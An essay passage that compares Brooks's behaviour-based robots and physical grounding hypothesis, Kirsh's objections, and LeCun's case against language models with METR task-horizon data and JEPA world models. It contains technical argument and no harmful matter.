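The robot Allen spent a few hours in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though Brooks noted that the people around it had been careful to move slowly. Two people could herd it through a doorway. If a sonar error gave it a goal behind a wall, it stopped where the pull of the goal balanced the push of the wall, until the idle timer started a new search. Exploration was supposed to use stereo vision, but that part was unfinished, so Allen used sonar instead.

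The 1986 design was less radical than what followed. It listed eight levels of competence, and the upper ones included building maps, reasoning about identifiable objects and planning changes to the world. Brooks still wanted the robot to model its surroundings in three dimensions.

### The world as its own best model

By 1990 Brooks had turned the engineering method into a theory of intelligence. Grounding is the connection between a symbol or word and the thing in the world it refers to. Traditional AI programs worked on symbols such as "box" and "banana" that had meaning only for the people who read the output. Under Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis, an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. The system therefore has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, and typed input and output do not count.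 Brooks reported that once he accepted this condition, he soon had no need for traditional symbols. His slogan was "the world is its own best model." Because the world is always up to date and contains every detail, he argued that a robot should sense it as often as needed instead of storing a copy.

Herbert, a robot that wandered round offices and took empty drink cans from desks, followed the slogan closely. Its modules sent no messages to one another and kept no information for longer than three seconds. A laser system drove the robot until its arm faced a can, but did not signal the arm. The arm started to move when wheel sensors showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. To get back to its starting point, Herbert used one set of turning rules when its fingers were apart and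 another when they were closed around a can, so the position of the fingers served as a memory.

Brooks reported that Herbert found cans in tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours. It completed the whole task, from searching to returning with the can, in one final demonstration. He wrote that the limiting factor was chips coming loose in their sockets, on average at least every fifteen minutes. These results are good evidence that the separate behaviours worked, but much weaker evidence that they worked reliably together.

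Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat. The first layers of its control program made it stand and then walk without sensing anything. Later layers used force sensors, whiskers and a tilt sensor to adjust its steps. No part of the program described the whole body, or even a whole leg. Pattie Maes and Brooks also programmed an early six-legged robot to learn to walk. Each leg's behaviours adjusted in response to the activity of the other legs and a switch on the belly that signalled a fall. The robot learned a steady gait in a minute or two.

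Some of these robots needed very little computation. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that avoided obstacles and chased moving objects, each ran on a single chip with 256 logic gates. Moravec had estimated that matching the human retina would take a billion instructions per second. Brooks avoided most of that computation by having each robot detect only what its task required, but a sensor that detects only whether something is near cannot find a cup in a cupboard.

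### Where Brooks and LeCun part

Brooks and LeCun both deny that a system can become fully intelligent by working on words alone, but they disagree about what is missing. LeCun wants a function that predicts the result of an action before the machine takes it, while Brooks designed the robot Herbert to have no expectations about what would happen next. Brooks also rejected explicit representations of goals, which LeCun's planner needs in order to compare outcomes.

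A robot that relies on sensing to carry the half-full cup of coffee can react without waiting for a new plan when the cup tilts or someone steps into its path. But it can't sense a spill coming until the coffee begins to move, and by then it may be too late. An engineer could add a layer that limits the arm's speed, but then the engineer has predicted the spill for the robot. Brooks's method works best when mistakes are small and easy to reverse, as they were for Allen, which could always turn round.

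Brooks and LeCun are closer on how detailed a model should be. Brooks most strongly criticized complete, objective models of the surroundings, and LeCun's models leave out most of the detail.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, called the current hopes for world models "probably reasonable" but complained that everyone defines the term to suit themselves. He thought it "wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars using machine learning to extract a world model from agents playing video games, because a game's code already contains one, in its geometry and physics engine, and that code can be read or licensed. The criticism is fair if the aim is to reproduce the game, but a game is also a cheap place to test a learning method meant for kitchens and streets, which have no source code.

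### Kirsh's objection

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) asked whether robots like these could ever lead to thought. He took Brooks to be claiming that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. He used "concept" to mean the ability to recognize a property that several things share and to consider whether other things might have it too. Someone with the concept *red* can think of red apples and red paint, including ones that do not exist.

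Kirsh conceded that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle can look for a distinctive corner, try a piece and let the fit settle the matter. Correct moves never spoil later ones, so the player has no need to think ahead. Kirsh argued that this works only when the present scene contains enough information to choose an action that will not cause serious trouble later. He listed five kinds of activity that fail the test:

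- dealing with other people, whose behaviour one often has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, for instance by taking precautions;
- seeing a situation from outside one's own viewpoint, as in following a new recipe or taking advice;
- solving problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs;
- creative activity, including much of conversation and music.

Making tea involves several of these. Reflexes might be enough for pouring and stirring, but the person making the tea has to work out how many guests are coming, whether there are enough cups, and how to stack the tray so that it stays stable on the way to the parlour.

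Kirsh also doubted that layers would transfer to new tasks. A hand controller that recognizes a soda can by a streak of red and a shiny curve will not pick up a coffee cup, because the two objects are alike only at a more abstract level than the controller uses. He did not accept that concepts are too slow for everyday action, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second.

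One of Brooks's replies appeared in his 1990 paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess". He argued that it was unfair to dismiss his robots for not yet being able to reason, since nobody complains that a medical diagnosis program cannot climb a mountain. The title makes the same point about elephants. This is a reasonable argument for patience, but it does not show that his method will eventually produce robots that can reason.

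Brooks gave a more substantial reply on representation. He said he had never ruled out all representations, only traditional symbolic ones, and cited Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric programmed to map office corridors. When Toto detected a new landmark, such as a wall or corridor, an unused group of modules was assigned to it and linked to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. When Toto was given a destination, a signal spread from that landmark's group through the links to the group for the robot's current position, and the signal's route gave the direction to travel. Toto could also predict the next landmark and detect when it was lost. Mataric's work on Toto appeared after Kirsh had written his paper, and it partly answers the point about things out of sight. It also weakens the slogan, because a map that predicts where a movement will lead is a small world model, even without a central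 store.

Brooks wrote in 1991 that nobody could yet say whether his approach would scale up to thought, and that the same was true of symbolic AI. He offered trends instead. His group had gone from a walking robot with 20 sensors to one with more than 150, and had found ways to switch whole groups of behaviours on and off. But in 1990 he had listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem, and an attempt to make robots acquire new behaviours through simulated evolution had failed. Other researchers were putting a symbolic planner on top of reactive layers. Brooks rejected that compromise and said his approach could extend to all of human intelligence.

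Brooks then tried to demonstrate his view. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) described a plan for a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to "think" by building on bodily experience and moving to progressively more abstract tasks. Brooks's group had started building a humanoid called Cog the year before, and went on to develop seven humanoid platforms. More than thirty years later, he does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048. So far the evidence favours Kirsh. Layered reflexes have produced capable simple machines, but nobody has extended them to making tea for guests.

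### What language models did to the hypothesis

LLMs can now follow a new recipe, take advice and hold a conversation, which were among Kirsh's examples of what reflexes could not do. They gained these abilities without the robots Brooks thought necessary or the hand-written symbols he opposed. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks acknowledged that LLMs had become proficient with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world". He called the change head-spinning for most researchers, including himself, but added that the models still have a strong tendency to make things up.

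The admission conflicts with his 1991 claim that an agent's symbols have no meaning unless it continually perceives and participates in the world. He applied this claim to a ten-year project by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum to enter the general knowledge behind an encyclopedia by hand, in the hope that the system would later learn by reading. Brooks predicted that they would have to keep adding more basic knowledge to explain what they had already entered. He thought this would continue until the system had some kind of body, but LLMs learned by reading without one.

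Alan Turing had made a similar mistake. In 1948 he gave language learning as his example of a field where a machine would need senses and the ability to move, and he recommended starting with games and code-breaking instead. Language turned out to be the field where machines could go longest without a body.

Williams reported that an LLM has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it hard for a defender of the physical grounding hypothesis to maintain that LLMs are not really intelligent. A defender could instead reply that LLMs are grounded indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the text. That may be true, but a defender who says so gives up the practical rule Brooks drew from the hypothesis, that a builder of intelligent systems must start with sensors and motors. His separate claim that perception and movement are the harder part of intelligence has held up much better.

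### Situated but not embodied

Brooks still thinks physical contact is indispensable for robots. The argument uses two definitions from 1991. Situated robots "do not deal with abstract descriptions, but with the here and now", which directly influences what they do. Embodied robots have bodies, and their physical actions immediately affect what they sense. A machine can have either property without the other, and Brooks gave an example of each combination:

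| | Embodied | Not embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Situated** | A warehouse cart that avoids people, and moves at a light push however heavy its load | A robot face that converses, matching its words and expressions to the other person |
| **Not situated** | A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning, using only a motion sensor, and lands in a net | A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers |

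The robot face has a physical body, but its task doesn't depend on forces between it and its surroundings. An LLM agent that edits files on a running computer and reacts to the results is in a similar position. *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, recommended software environments of this kind. It argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, and that operating systems and databases were real environments in which experiments cost far less. The amount of code that AI now writes supports that argument for work done on computers.

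Brooks complained in 2026 that robot companies were treating physical work as the same kind of problem. He wrote that current training for walking and handling objects ignores a robot's forces and inertia or tries to cancel them out, which leaves machines that are merely situated, "just apps with legs and arms". He considered this the most important sentence in the scorecard. His main example was elderly care. A robot helper has to control the swing of a closing door, take an object from someone's hand and support a person who suddenly leans on it, and in each case the right movement depends on forces that change during the contact. He doubts humanoids for a related reason, which is that video of human hands records almost nothing about touch.

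Brooks has a commercial interest here. His company, Robust.AI, makes the warehouse cart, and he says investors have asked him why anyone would build wheeled robots when humanoids are about to take over most manual jobs. But his criticism can be tested without relying on his judgement. He is wrong about the training if robots trained mainly on video learn to steady a person getting out of a bath. If they get better at folding towels but remain unsafe to lean on, there is a real gap between situated and embodied machines.

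## Yann LeCun's case against relying on language

LeCun agrees with Brooks that language is the wrong foundation for intelligence, but he attributes language models' limits to the lack of a predictive model of the world rather than the lack of a body. He won the 2018 Turing Award for developing convolutional neural networks, which are used in much of modern computer vision. He spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta before starting AMI Labs, which builds world models (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). AMI has raised more than $1 billion (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026), so LeCun has money at stake in this dispute, as do the companies he criticizes.

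LeCun grants that language models are useful and that people will pay for them, but he denies that they lead to human-level intelligence. In the Brown lecture and later talks, he has based his case on a definition of intelligence, the amount of data a child takes in, and the way AI agents choose their actions. The Brown slides omit an older argument about accumulating errors, but it appears in a paper he co-wrote earlier in 2026.

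### Intelligence as fast learning

LeCun equates intelligence with handling new tasks after little or no training, so in a September keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision he proposed measuring it by how fast a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn that fast. According to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he said that someone who succeeds only because they trained on the task itself is following a recipe.

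LeCun and three co-authors turn this into a goal for the field in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). A system with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They prefer this goal to AGI because they think human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. He seems good at chess only because other people are worse, and Moravec made the same point about arithmetic.

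Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They called the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true of brains, but equally true of any machine LeCun or anyone else could build. On this point, the two sides mostly disagree about what "general" means.

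The paper also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best at every possible problem. But most possible problems have no pattern, and nobody needs them solved, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single machine that is good at law, plumbing and protein folding.

LeCun's definition also doesn't count against LLMs by itself, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that it doesn't dictate an architecture. If a programmer describes an unfamiliar file format to a language model and gets back a working converter, the model has done a new task without further training. Recent models also do well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. "No training" has to mean no training on that particular task, since the ten-year-old who fills a dishwasher at the first attempt has handled plates and doors for years. The same standard applies to the model, even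 if it had seen thousands of similar converters, as a defender of LeCun might object.

The other paper behind this part of the lecture, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), makes the more specific complaint that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, while children never stop learning. The paper distinguishes learning from observation, as when infants get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language, from learning from action, as when they work out how to walk by trial and error. Children switch between the two as needed, whereas engineers decide for an AI system which data it gets, which method it uses and when it trains. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose a controller that would make these decisions inside the system. They argue that a larger training set can't replace it, because real life keeps producing new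 cases.

Language models do adjust to instructions and corrections within a conversation, but their parameters stay the same, so they lose what they pick up unless it remains in their input or in saved notes. This is a weakness in an assistant that should improve at a job over several months, but it has little to do with language. A world model with fixed parameters would have the same weakness, and developers could keep training an LLM after release if they found a reliable way to do so.

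### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun often compares the text that trains an LLM with what a small child sees. The Brown slides give these figures:

1. A typical LLM trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.
2. That is about 2 × 10¹³ words. A person reading 250 words a minute for nine hours a day gets through 135,000 words a day, and would need some 400,000 years.
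3. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds.
4. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. The child has therefore received about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes.

LeCun concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than an LLM, and that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The two totals are so close that a small change in the rough figure of one byte per second would reverse their order, but his argument depends only on the totals being comparable.

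A more serious problem is that bytes measure storage, and much of what they store is predictable. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, that token provides only 2 bits of new information (−log₂ 0.25), although it takes up 24 bits on disk. If 2 bits were the average, the whole text would contain 7.5 × 10¹² bytes of information that the model could not predict. To match that in 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds, the child would have to receive about 130,000 unpredictable bytes a second, or 6.5% of the optic nerves' traffic. A child might receive that much while running through a crowd, but surely not while looking at a bedroom wall. LeCun's slides give no estimate of how much of the traffic is unpredictable.

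LeCun has two good replies. The eye has already removed a lot of redundancy, since each retina has 60 to 100 million light-sensitive cells and only about a million outgoing fibres. Learning also requires some predictability, and nobody learns anything from random static, which is as unpredictable as data can be. So neither the total number of bytes nor the number of unpredictable ones measures how much a learner gains. Text condenses what millions of people found out, including things no toddler could discover by looking, but writers leave out much of what every reader already knows from experience. People blind from birth receive none of these visual bytes and still learn to reason and plan.

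LeCun's own work suggests that machines aren't short of video. V-JEPA 2, a model he presented in the lecture, was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it can't clear a table. The child also touches and moves things, which may matter more than the hours of looking. Dupoux and colleagues note that systems trained only on observation have trouble telling causes from correlations.

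The developers of the leading language models no longer train them on text alone. People upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour, by LeCun's count, so these companies could easily collect more visual data than any child receives. LeCun thinks this wouldn't help them, because models that generate tokens do not work on continuous, noisy data such as video. The comparison of bytes doesn't support this claim about architecture. It is a reasonable argument against training on text alone, but few of LeCun's opponents still propose that.

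### Errors that accumulate

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that all *n* tokens are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.01, this is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat the argument, citing a 2024 lecture by LeCun at Harvard, and write that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

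The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on several assumptions. One is that each position has a single right token, when in fact a writer can phrase most sentences in many acceptable ways. Another is that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. The most important is that a mistake can never be repaired. Suppose instead that a model which has gone wrong has a probability *r* of getting back on track at each step. The probability of being on track after *n* steps is then

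*r*/(*r* + *e*) + [*e*/(*r* + *e*)] × (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ.

For *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, this gives:

| Steps | On track, no recovery | On track, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.91 |

If the system can recover from mistakes, the probability levels off instead of falling to zero. This second model overestimates this probability where mistakes are permanent, for example when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. It is more accurate than LeCun's version for a draft proof or program.

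Even without recovery from errors, the formula sets no fixed limit on task length. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*), which is 69 steps when *e* is 0.01 and 693 when it is 0.001. Reducing the error rate tenfold lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate. To show that LLMs are a dead end, LeCun would need to explain why *e* cannot keep falling.

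His own design also has this problem, since errors add up when a planner applies its world model repeatedly. He deals with this by having the model's upper levels make long-range predictions in less detail. A robot can also look again and replan after each movement. A coding agent gets a similar correction when it runs its program and reads the error message.

### How long a task agents can finish

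METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measurements that bear on this argument. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, have AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the agents' success rate to the time people took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs.

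If agents failed through independent slips, success would be largely a matter of luck, and repeated attempts at the same task would give mixed results. METR normally runs each task six times, so an agent with a 50% chance on every run would succeed on all six in only 1.6% of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports far more consistent results for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore came from tasks it could not do at all, not from accumulated slips.

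Horizons have also grown quickly. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability (a lower *e*) and better adaptation to mistakes (a higher *r*), along with better reasoning and tool use. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that its tasks at that time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

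Two reanalyses suggest that the growth is real but the exact numbers are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

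A 50% success rate is also far too low for many jobs, so LeCun could still be partly right. If failures did occur at a constant rate, as the formula assumes, the horizon for 99% success would be 69 times shorter than the one for 50%, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 10 minutes. METR expects the trend at high reliability to look similar, but it has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks.

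Results outside tidy software tasks are worse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new tasks included designing AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical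 arguments.

These failures fit LeCun's view that LLMs are strong mainly in code and mathematics. The compounding-error argument doesn't explain them very well, because scoring an argument doesn't require an especially long output. A missing model of the physical world isn't an obvious explanation either, since the work is entirely verbal. The lack of quick, accurate feedback, which Narayanan emphasized, explains them at least as well.

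### Reacting and planning

LeCun's most important argument is that LLM agents only react, while a reliable agent would plan with a world model. He told the Brown audience that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and he called acting without such predictions bad and possibly dangerous. He went further in an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, saying that LLMs are "completely incapable" of such prediction.

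In the September keynote, LeCun said that a network does no reasoning while producing a single token. Developers compensate by having the model write many more tokens before its answer, a method called chain of thought. He told Gamble that this was a "very, very inefficient" way to make a network approximate reasoning.

Inefficient reasoning is still reasoning, though. A model with time to deliberate can write down an approach, work out what would follow, find a contradiction and try something else. It can carry out this search over a sequence of tokens, just as a person can with pencil and paper. Dupoux and colleagues classify methods partly by when the system solves its problem. A purely reactive system does so during training, by compiling experience into a policy, while a planner does so when it acts. Reasoning models do some of both, because reinforcement learning shapes their behavior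 in advance and they then use further computation on each problem.

LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and code because he thinks reasoning in those fields consists largely of manipulating symbols. That exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot search. Proving a hard theorem involves trying ideas and dropping those that fail, and Williams reported that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In a more defensible version of his claim, LeCun says LLMs can search only where words or symbols capture the consequences of each step. He said in Seoul in October that most information about the real world is much less predictable than language, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

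Many consequences outside mathematics can be put into words. A language model can work out that emailing a customer list to the wrong person will cause trouble, but it is much less clear whether the model can work out how far a waiter can tilt a loaded tray. Many office tasks involve the first kind of prediction and most kitchen tasks involve the second, so this version of the argument is a stronger objection to robots built on LLMs than to agents that work on computers.

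Coding agents also need less foresight than LeCun suggests, because they can often try an action and undo it. They run the program, read the result and restore the earlier version if it failed. Brooks's robots similarly relied on feedback from the world instead of an internal model. This approach fails when an action can't be undone, which is common in kitchens and hospitals but also happens on computers, such as when an agent sends money. An agent that can describe the likely damage still has to stop and do so before it acts, and LeCun's design would build that check into every decision.

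Goldfeder and colleagues note that even classical planning problems, the kind STRIPS handled, quickly become intractable in the worst case. LeCun's planner would therefore need something like a policy to suggest which actions to consider.

### Advice to researchers

Near the end of the Brown lecture, LeCun advised scientists interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs, and he repeated the advice in September. He also told them to abandon generative models and to replace reinforcement learning with model-predictive control, using reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. But reinforcement learning drove many of the recent gains in mathematics and code, so this part of the advice would have steered people away from some of the field's most successful work.

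LeCun's reason for the advice is sound only if LLMs stall short of human-level intelligence even after developers add video, tools and longer deliberation, some other method gets further, and that method does so without much help from LLMs. The last condition looks doubtful, since AI already writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. If LLMs speed up research on world models too, a student who improves LLMs is helping LeCun's programme.

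A more modest argument supports the same advice. According to LeCun, investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that is counting on LLMs to reach human level, so one more student working on them may add little. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that concentrating on one architecture slows progress because researchers explore fewer alternatives. A student could accept this argument and choose world models even while thinking that LLMs will probably succeed.

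LeCun said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Anyone who takes the advice now will have to do so without that evidence, and a student starting a doctorate could finish it before the evidence exists.

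## JEPA: how LeCun's world models work and what they have achieved

LeCun set out his alternative to language models in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He called it a position paper and wrote that others had already proposed almost all of its ideas in some form. His contribution was to combine them into a design for a complete agent, with a method for training its hardest part, the world model. Researchers have since built several such world models and tested them on robot arms and in simulations.

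### Six modules and one decision

The agent in the 2022 paper has six modules:

- Perception turns sensor readings into a representation of the current state.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from an action.
- The cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort.
- The actor proposes actions.
- The short-term memory stores states and their costs.
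- The configurator adjusts the other five modules to suit the task.

The cost of a state *s* is the sum of two terms, *C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*). The intrinsic cost, *IC*, covers basic drives such as avoiding damage and keeping the battery charged. Engineers fix it in advance, so that learning can't push the agent towards bad behaviour. The critic, *TC*, is a network that learns to estimate future intrinsic costs.

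A robot carrying a half-full cup of coffee to the sink would decide what to do as follows:

1. Perception encodes the camera image as a state, *s*[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, *a*[0], *a*[1] and so on, such as a quick swing of the arm.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another: *s*[*t* + 1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states. Coffee on the floor makes the total high.
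5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 run again until the total stops falling.
6. The robot carries out the first action or first few actions, then starts again with a new image.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

Step 5 can be efficient because every module is differentiable. A computer can therefore calculate which small change to each action would reduce the cost, instead of trying changes at random.

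Planning this way is still slow, and LeCun assumed that the agent has a single world model that can handle only one task at a time. He therefore gave the actor a faster mode, a policy that goes straight from the state to an action. The agent can train this policy to reproduce its own successful plans, so skills that once took deliberation become automatic. The policy can also supply the first proposal in step 2. The robot systems built so far test only part of this design. They have perception, a world model, an actor and a very simple cost, but no configurator or intrinsic cost.

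### Predicting representations

A network that predicts video has to produce a value for every pixel, including those that show carpet texture or leaves moving in the wind. LeCun argues that nobody can predict such details far ahead and that trying to do so wastes enormous resources. A JEPA instead predicts a representation of the future that can leave out those details.

Let *x* be what the network receives, such as the current video frame, and let *y* be what it has to predict, such as the next one. An encoder turns each into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the second list from the first and the action *a*:

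*s*ₓ = Enc(*x*), *s*ᵧ = Enc(*y*), *ŝ*ᵧ = Pred(*s*ₓ, *a*).

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations, ‖*ŝ*ᵧ − *s*ᵧ‖².

Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for the cup's position and one for the coffee level. If the prediction is (0.6, 0.5) and the encoder gives (0.7, 0.5) for the real next frame, the loss is 0.1² + 0² = 0.01. The pattern on the tablecloth adds nothing to the loss because the encoder has left it out. Real representations have hundreds of numbers or more, and nobody decides in advance what each one stands for.

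Sometimes several futures are possible. A car approaching a fork may go left or right, and an average of the two would place it between the roads. LeCun's design therefore lets the predictor take an extra input, *z*, which might be 0 for left and 1 for right. *z* must carry very little information, or the predictor could copy the answer from it. Most of the systems tested on robots leave *z* out and predict one future for each sequence of actions.

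### Collapse and the remedies for it

The encoder and predictor can reduce the loss to zero by always outputting (0, 0). The network then predicts perfectly but represents a full cup and an empty one identically. Researchers call this failure collapse. It can happen in a JEPA because training can alter both the prediction and the target. It can't happen in a network that predicts pixels, because the target is a real image that training can't alter. Collapse may also be partial, with representations that vary in only a few directions.

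One remedy is to also train the network on mismatched pairs, such as a frame and an unrelated image, and penalize it when their representations are similar. LeCun opposes these contrastive methods because the number of mismatched examples they need may grow exponentially with the size of the representation.

I-JEPA, which learns from images, and V-JEPA, which learns from video, use two copies of the encoder. Training adjusts the first copy, with parameters *θ*, to reduce the loss. The second copy encodes the targets, and its parameters *θ̄* only follow the first copy slowly:

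*θ̄* ← *m θ̄* + (1 − *m*) *θ*.

With *m* = 0.999, for example, the target encoder moves a thousandth of the way towards the other encoder at each step. Training therefore can't reduce the loss by directly shifting the targets to match the predictions. But the constant solution still has zero loss, and theory does not fully explain why training usually avoids it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not, in general, minimize any well-defined quantity.

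Another method, VICReg, adds two penalties to the loss, both computed over a batch, the group of examples the network processes together. The variance penalty applies to any number in the representation whose standard deviation across the batch falls below a threshold, so a constant encoder gets the full penalty. The covariance penalty grows when two numbers in the representation rise and fall together, which discourages the network from storing the same fact many times. The drawback is that engineers have to balance the terms. PLDM, a world model that uses an extended version of VICReg, has seven terms in its loss and six weights to tune.

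Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced these measures with a single penalty called SIGReg. It pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points that is equally wide in every direction and has a bell-shaped profile along each. Testing the shape of a cloud with hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg picks *M* random directions, projects all the points onto each one, and measures how far the result is from a bell curve:

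SIGReg(*Z*) = (1/*M*) Σ *T*(*Z u*⁽ᵐ⁾).

Here *Z* holds the representations in the batch, *u*⁽ᵐ⁾ is a random direction, and *T* is a standard statistical test. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if their projections match in every direction. A collapsed encoder's projections form a single spike in every direction, so it receives a large penalty.

Balestriero and LeCun chose this shape because they proved that it minimizes the expected error on later tasks when those tasks aren't known in advance. Equal width helps, for example, when someone fits a linear predictor to the representations. The uncertainty in the predictor's coefficients is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over the directions. Two directions with variance 1 each give 1 + 1 = 2. Variances of 1.9 and 0.1 have the same total, but give 1/1.9 + 1/0.1, or about 10.5. Engineers who do know the task, however,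 may want to give more variance to the features that matter for it.

SIGReg works well in practice, but the theory may not explain why. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) showed that LeJEPA's representations do not reach the Gaussian target and argued that the target is too strict. In an isotropic Gaussian, a point's distance from the centre is independent of its direction, but LeJEPA's prediction loss makes the two depend on each other. Das and Chaudhari's looser penalty controls distance and direction separately, and it matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a large image-recognition benchmark with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

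### Predictable but irrelevant

A JEPA's main claimed advantage is that it can drop unpredictable details, but training can also make it drop information it needs. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *H-JEPA* with DROID, a collection of videos in which people remotely operate robot arms in many different rooms. The room stays the same throughout a clip, so it is very easy to predict, and the encoder came to represent the room and discard the arm. SIGReg did not prevent this because the variety of rooms was enough to spread the representations out. The model was useless for planning.

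Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by adding another term to the loss. The network now also had to infer the action that led from one representation to the next, which it could not do without representing the arm. LeCun had suggested in 2022 that a JEPA might need extra prediction tasks to steer it towards useful information. The fix is reasonable, but it means that prediction alone does not reliably find the right level of abstraction. The new term might not help with the coffee, because sloshing is hard to predict and a network can infer how the arm moved without representing it.

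### Planning towards a picture

V-JEPA 2 is the largest test of the approach on real robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained it in two stages (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). In the first, an encoder with up to a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Parts of each clip were hidden, and the network predicted the representations of the hidden parts. In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot video from the DROID dataset. This predictor also received the robot's actions, so it could learn their effects. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

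To use it, a person supplies a photograph of the finished task. The robot then works through a loop:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photograph into representations.
2. The planner draws many sequences of actions at random.
3. The predictor works out the representation to which each sequence would lead.
4. The planner scores each sequence by how far its final representation is from that of the goal.
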